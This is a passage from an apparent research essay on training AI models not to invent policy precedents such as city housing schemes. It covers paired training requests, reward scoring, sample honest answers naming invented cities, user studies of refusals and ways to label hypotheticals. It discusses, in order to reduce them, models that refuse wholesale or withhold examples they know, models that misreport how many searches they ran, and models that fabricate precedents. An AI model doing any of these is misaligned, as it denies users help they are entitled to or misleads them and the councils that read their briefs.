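The training would use pairs of similar requests, one with real answers and one without. Ivgi and colleagues made such pairs by replacing the subject of a real question with a made-up name. Naboulsi checked more carefully that no correct citation existed, by searching four catalogues for similar titles and then comparing meanings. In a trial, that check caught all 30 near-duplicates but also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were related but different. Rejecting too many candidates is the safer mistake, since a wrong "none exists" label would teach the model to deny real programmes.

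The proposal replaces those catalogues with the records of US state programmes described earlier. One request might be for three states whose mobile crisis teams include a social worker, and the paired request might be for three states whose teams include a tenant representative.

The developer would then find out what this particular model knows. It would answer each request in ten separate conversations, without web search, and a programme would count as known if the model named it and described it correctly in at least eight. The example answer would depend on the result:

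| Matching programmes in the records | Known to the model | Example answer to a request for three |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Four | Three of the four |
| Five | Two | Those two, and an admission that it knows no third |
| Five | None | An admission that it knows of none |
| None | One near match | The near match, with the missing feature stated |
| None | None | An admission that it knows of none |

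The right answer to the same request could differ between two models. The developer would also have to repeat the test during training, because the model's knowledge can change. With web search, the right answer would depend on what the model had found and confirmed in that conversation.

To prevent blanket refusal, half of the requests should have at least three programmes that the model knows. A set of 2,000 could have 1,000 such requests, 500 with one or two known programmes, and 500 with none. A model that refused everything would match the example answers at most a quarter of the time. The pairs also help, because their wording is so similar that the model can't learn to refuse whenever someone mentions a state programme. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing while maintaining its performance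 on answerable ones.

In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the model could gain 0.4 points for each real programme with the requested feature, up to the number requested, and lose 0.6 for each false or misdescribed one. An honest near match could add 0.1. Admitting that it had no example would score 0, so a model that knew one would score higher by naming it. General remarks and correct facts about housing law would also score 0.

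When testing the model on policy areas held back from training, the developer should measure how often it withholds real examples it could have given, as well as how often it invents or misdescribes examples. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Similarly, the developer could reject any version of the model that withheld more than, say, 5% of the examples it could give before this training.

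## Wording the answer when there is no real example

A model trained not to invent programmes still has to answer when it has no real example to offer. "I can't help with that" would be honest, but it would leave the writer with an unfinished brief and no idea whether to keep looking.

In a more useful answer, the assistant first says plainly that it has no example. It then describes what it searched, or admits that it couldn't search, because "I found none" means little if the writer doesn't know where it looked. If a real case comes close, the assistant names it and explains how it differs from the request. It also suggests where the writer could look or ask, such as a register of housing programmes or a tenants' union.

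A near match needs as much checking as an exact one, because an answer that admits to having no real example can still contain false claims. If the assistant isn't confident that the near match is real, it should leave it out.

### Answers to the constructed request

The answers below respond to "Name three real city programmes that pay tenants to report empty flats." The cities in them are invented, and "[link]" stands for a link to the page described.

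If the model knows one fitting programme, it should name it and admit that it is two short. Without web search, it could answer:

> I know of one example, not three. Norvale pays tenants a fee for each empty flat they report, once an inspector confirms it. I can't search the web here, so I'd check with Norvale's housing office that the scheme is still running before citing it. The staff may also know of other cities that do this.

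With search, it can replace the warning about its memory with a source:

> You asked for three examples, and I found one. Norvale pays tenants a fee for each confirmed report of an empty flat, according to the rules on its housing office's website [link]. I ran nine searches in English and found no second city. Norvale's housing office may know of others.

If a fitting programme exists but the model has never learned of it, the answer without search has to be the same as when no programme exists, because the model can't tell these situations apart:

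> I don't know of a city that pays tenants to report empty flats, and I can't search the web here. One may well exist, because small housing schemes often get little coverage. A tenants' union or an association of city housing departments would be a good place to ask. In the meantime, I can write the paragraph without an example.

Search may then find the programme. In this answer, the assistant claims only what the page shows:

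> I found one example, not three. Pellworth's 2025 housing budget sets aside money to pay tenants who report empty flats [link]. I couldn't find out whether the city has paid anyone yet, so I wouldn't call it a success until you've asked the housing office. I ran ten searches in English and found no other city.

If no such programme exists, or the search misses it, the answer should make clear how little an empty search proves:

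> I found no city that pays tenants to report empty flats. I ran 14 searches in English and Spanish, mostly of council websites and local news. They could easily have missed a small scheme, so I wouldn't write that no city does this. An association of city housing departments could ask its members.

The software that runs the searches should supply the number from its own log, since a model that gave up early might misreport it.

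When the model knows only a near match and can't search, it could answer:

> I don't know of a city that pays tenants to report empty flats. The closest I know of is Orrin Falls, which takes reports by phone but, as far as I know, doesn't pay for them. I can't search the web here, but the city could confirm that. A tenants' union might know of a closer match.

With search, it can also explain what the near match is good for:

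> I ran 11 searches in English and found no city that pays tenants to report empty flats. The closest is Orrin Falls, which takes reports by phone, but its web page doesn't mention any payment [link]. You could cite it to show that a city can run a reporting line, but not that paying tenants works. The city's housing office could confirm whether it pays for reports.

### How people react to an admission of ignorance

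One objection to these answers is that people would rather have their three examples, and there is good evidence that they would. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 adults in the United States rate an AI system's responses to 18 general questions. Some responses were correct, some were false, and for most participants two or four of the 18 were refusals.

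Participants rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals. The table gives their average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 responses | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

When refusals were rare, giving a reason was clearly helpful. When there were four, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Participants also thought the system's other answers were no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

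These refusals were much less useful than the answers suggested above. They consisted of "I'm unable to answer that question", sometimes followed by a stock reason, such as a lack of relevant information. They didn't include a near match or suggest anyone to ask. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating than ones that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. The participants also had nothing to lose from a false answer, whereas a policy writer may have to defend one in front of a council.

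Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was also only slightly lower for people who saw two refusals with reasons (3.21) than for people who saw none (3.38). But people preferred false answers to refusals, which is further evidence that training on users' ratings could reward invented examples.

### Wording the uncertainty

*U-Lens* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in long AI answers, describes several choices that earlier researchers have examined, including how strongly and from whose perspective to express uncertainty, and which piece of text to attach it to.

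Stronger hedging isn't always better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hedging made people less confident in an AI system's answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. This would happen if the hedges made people doubt right and wrong answers alike. In policy examples, a hedge is more useful if it separates the solid part of a claim from the doubtful part. If the assistant writes "Orrin Falls has a reporting line, but I'm not sure it still takes calls", the writer only has to check whether the line still works. A general warning such as "some of this may be inaccurate" would leave them to check the whole claim.

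Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. First-person wording also helps when an example is missing, because "I don't know of one" describes the assistant's knowledge, while "there are no known examples" sounds like the result of a survey.

General disclaimers seem to do little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) studied them in a randomised trial on clinical decision-making and stated their conclusion in the title, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements on their reasoning.

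According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer. They may even take a line like "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest, and trust it more. So the objection that users ignore constant caveats is largely correct, and it is a reason to write fewer of them. An answer that names two well-documented programmes and one doubtful one should have a single warning, next to the doubtful one.

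Even a specific warning may not be enough. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) includes a small study in which people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of 47 cases. Participants' confidence shifted during the study, but they changed their answers in only three cases. The study was too small to measure how common this is. Still, a writer who has built a paragraph around an example may well keep it after becoming less sure of it, so withholding a very doubtful name is safer than offering it with a warning.

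Links have a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier experiments that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they don't support the claim. The answers above therefore describe what each page contains. A writer who is told that a page contains the rules, but finds a press release there, will know that something is wrong.

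### When the writer wants a finished draft

Writers often ask for a whole brief instead of a list of examples, and a missing precedent then leaves a gap in the middle of a paragraph. The assistant can handle this gap in several ways.

| Option | Possible wording in the draft | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marked gap | "[EXAMPLE NEEDED: a city that pays tenants to report empty flats. An AI search on 3 December 2026 found none.]" | Somebody has to fill it or delete it |
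| Labelled hypothetical | "An imaginary city that paid €50 for the first confirmed report of each of its 500 empty flats would spend at most €25,000 on rewards." | It illustrates the cost but can't show that any city has made the scheme work |
| Argument from principle | "Tenants are well placed to notice that the flat next door is empty, and a small payment would give them a reason to report it." | Opponents can still ask where it has worked |
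| Presenting it as new | "We found no city that pays tenants to report empty flats, so we propose a six-month pilot in one district." | The organisation must actually have looked |

The last option, "the first city in the world", would need a source covering every city, because it means that no other city has done it. It makes a good headline, but "we found no city" is easier to defend, especially if a footnote gives the date and extent of the search. Proposing a pilot also suits the audience, since most of the cities in the OECD's survey used pilots to judge new ideas.

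The word "we" can also make a statement false. If only the assistant has searched, an organisation that publishes "we found no city" is reporting a search it didn't do. Unless the user confirms that someone there has looked, the assistant should leave the sentence out or mark it for checking.

For most drafts, the best default is probably to argue from principle and leave a marked gap for an example at the end of the paragraph. The editor can fill the gap if someone finds a real programme, or delete the marker if nobody does, and the paragraph will still make sense. This largely meets the demand for a complete draft, because the writer gets a page they could send the same day.

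The assistant should also say in the chat that the draft has no real example, even if the draft reads well without one. The writer may have asked for a precedent because the committee insists on one, and might not notice that it's missing from a smooth paragraph of general argument.

### How a label gets lost

Suppose an assistant writes in the chat, "I made up the city below to show how the scheme might work," above a paragraph that begins "Tessel Bay pays tenants €50 for each report." The writer copies only the paragraph into a brief. A colleague who never saw the chat shortens it to a bullet point, and someone else puts the bullet point on a leaflet. The leaflet now presents an invented example as real, although nobody lied.

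*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study in which 77 people worked with a model that researchers had set up to give plausible misinformation. Participants who relied on the model too heavily often copied and pasted whole paragraphs, and accepted false information even when they hesitated over it.

A label has to be in the draft as well as in the chat. Yellow highlighting disappears when someone pastes the text without formatting, and margin comments disappear when someone exports the final version. Words in square brackets and capitals, such as "[EXAMPLE NEEDED]", usually survive both. They also look out of place on a printed page, and an editor can search for them before publication.

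The assistant should label a hypothetical within the sentence that describes it. If the label is a separate opening line, such as "Consider the following scenario", an editor can cut it, and what remains may read like a report. An editor is less likely to remove "imaginary" from "an imaginary city that paid €50" by accident, and even without that word, "would spend" shows that nothing has happened. The assistant should also leave out city names, founding dates and oddly precise results. A detail like "cut vacancies by 18%" adds nothing to the explanation, and it is the sort of detail people quote.

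### What developers' rules ask for

Two leading developers have published rules that cover much of this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant. It also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications. That would rule out answering the request for tenant rewards with "Orrin Falls has an innovative programme for reporting empty flats", which is true but implies a payment.

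The constitution criticizes excessive caution just as strongly. The faults it lists include needless caveats, deliberately vague answers, and doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user. An assistant that replaced the requested precedent with general argument, without saying so, would commit the last of these.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent document, ranks possible answers in its October 2025 version. From best to worst, they are:

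1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

By this ranking, "I think Norvale may run one" is worse than "I don't know" if Norvale runs no such scheme, and better if it does. But the assistant has to choose an answer before it knows whether Norvale runs one, and without a confidence target, the ranking can't determine how sure the assistant should be before naming a city.

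The same version advises models to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences. They should use ordinary phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I believe", and give percentages only on request. A model trained to attach a figure such as 40% to each programme would therefore need to put that figure into words for most users.

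Some of the document's sample answers resemble those suggested here. When a user asks for an MD5 hash (a code computed from a piece of text) that the model hasn't memorised, the recommended answer is for the model to say so and name a tool that can compute it. In another example, where a user asks why one company wants to buy another, calling everything speculation breaks the rules, because the model could have passed on what reports suggest and noted that neither company has confirmed it.

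OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to a request that assumes three programmes exist. However, the notes also describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that was meant to reduce unnecessary caveats.

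OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their models to write one-sided pieces. In an example from OpenAI's document, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and the model is supposed to write it. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, which Claude presents as true, from performative ones, which Claude and the user both know are not a direct expression of Claude's own views. A persuasive essay is performative, so Claude isn't lying if it argues for a position it wouldn't take itself.

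The allowance for one-sided persuasive writing should not cover an invented precedent. A campaigner who asks for a one-sided brief knows that the assistant wrote the opinions to order, but doesn't know that it also made up Tessel Bay. If they asked for real programmes, they will take the name as a fact, so the assistant is asserting it sincerely even in a persuasive essay.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its rules as partly a target for future behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's high hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's test suggests that Anthropic's constitution is partly a target too.

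### Invented illustrations in advocacy

Advocates have always used invented examples, so campaigners may object that this guidance is too strict. Aristotle counted fables among the legitimate forms of argument by example, and a charity may explain a new benefit by following an imaginary family through the application. Fables deceive nobody because listeners know that foxes don't talk, but a city that pays tenants €50 per report sounds like a real case they could look up.

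OpenAI's rules include a related case in which a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics and the model supplies them. Under the rules, this isn't lying when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Readers of satire usually have no such expectation either. But if a campaigner writes, "Make up a city that does this, and don't label it", the councillors who read the brief won't know that the city is invented, even though the campaigner does.

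The honesty rules don't fully settle this case, because they mainly concern what the assistant tells the user. Anthropic uses its rules on avoiding harm to decide whether Claude should help a user mislead someone else. OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. In this case, a council could spend public money on a scheme because it wrongly believes that another city has already made it work.

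Labelling a story "imaginary" can weaken it, because readers may care less about a family they know is fictional. The campaigner can reasonably object to this, since the measure may be a good one and a story helps people picture it. But the label leaves the explanation of how the scheme works intact. For a supposed precedent, the label mostly removes readers' belief that a city has actually done this, which the campaigner was never entitled to.

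Stories based on real people fall between real examples and invented ones. If a tenant reported an empty flat and asks to stay anonymous, the writer only needs to note that the name has been changed, because the events happened. If the writer has combined five tenants' experiences into one character, they should explain that too, because no single person went through all of it. An assistant can help write either kind of story, but only from material the campaigner supplies. If the campaigner has no interviews, the character is imaginary and the draft should label them that way.
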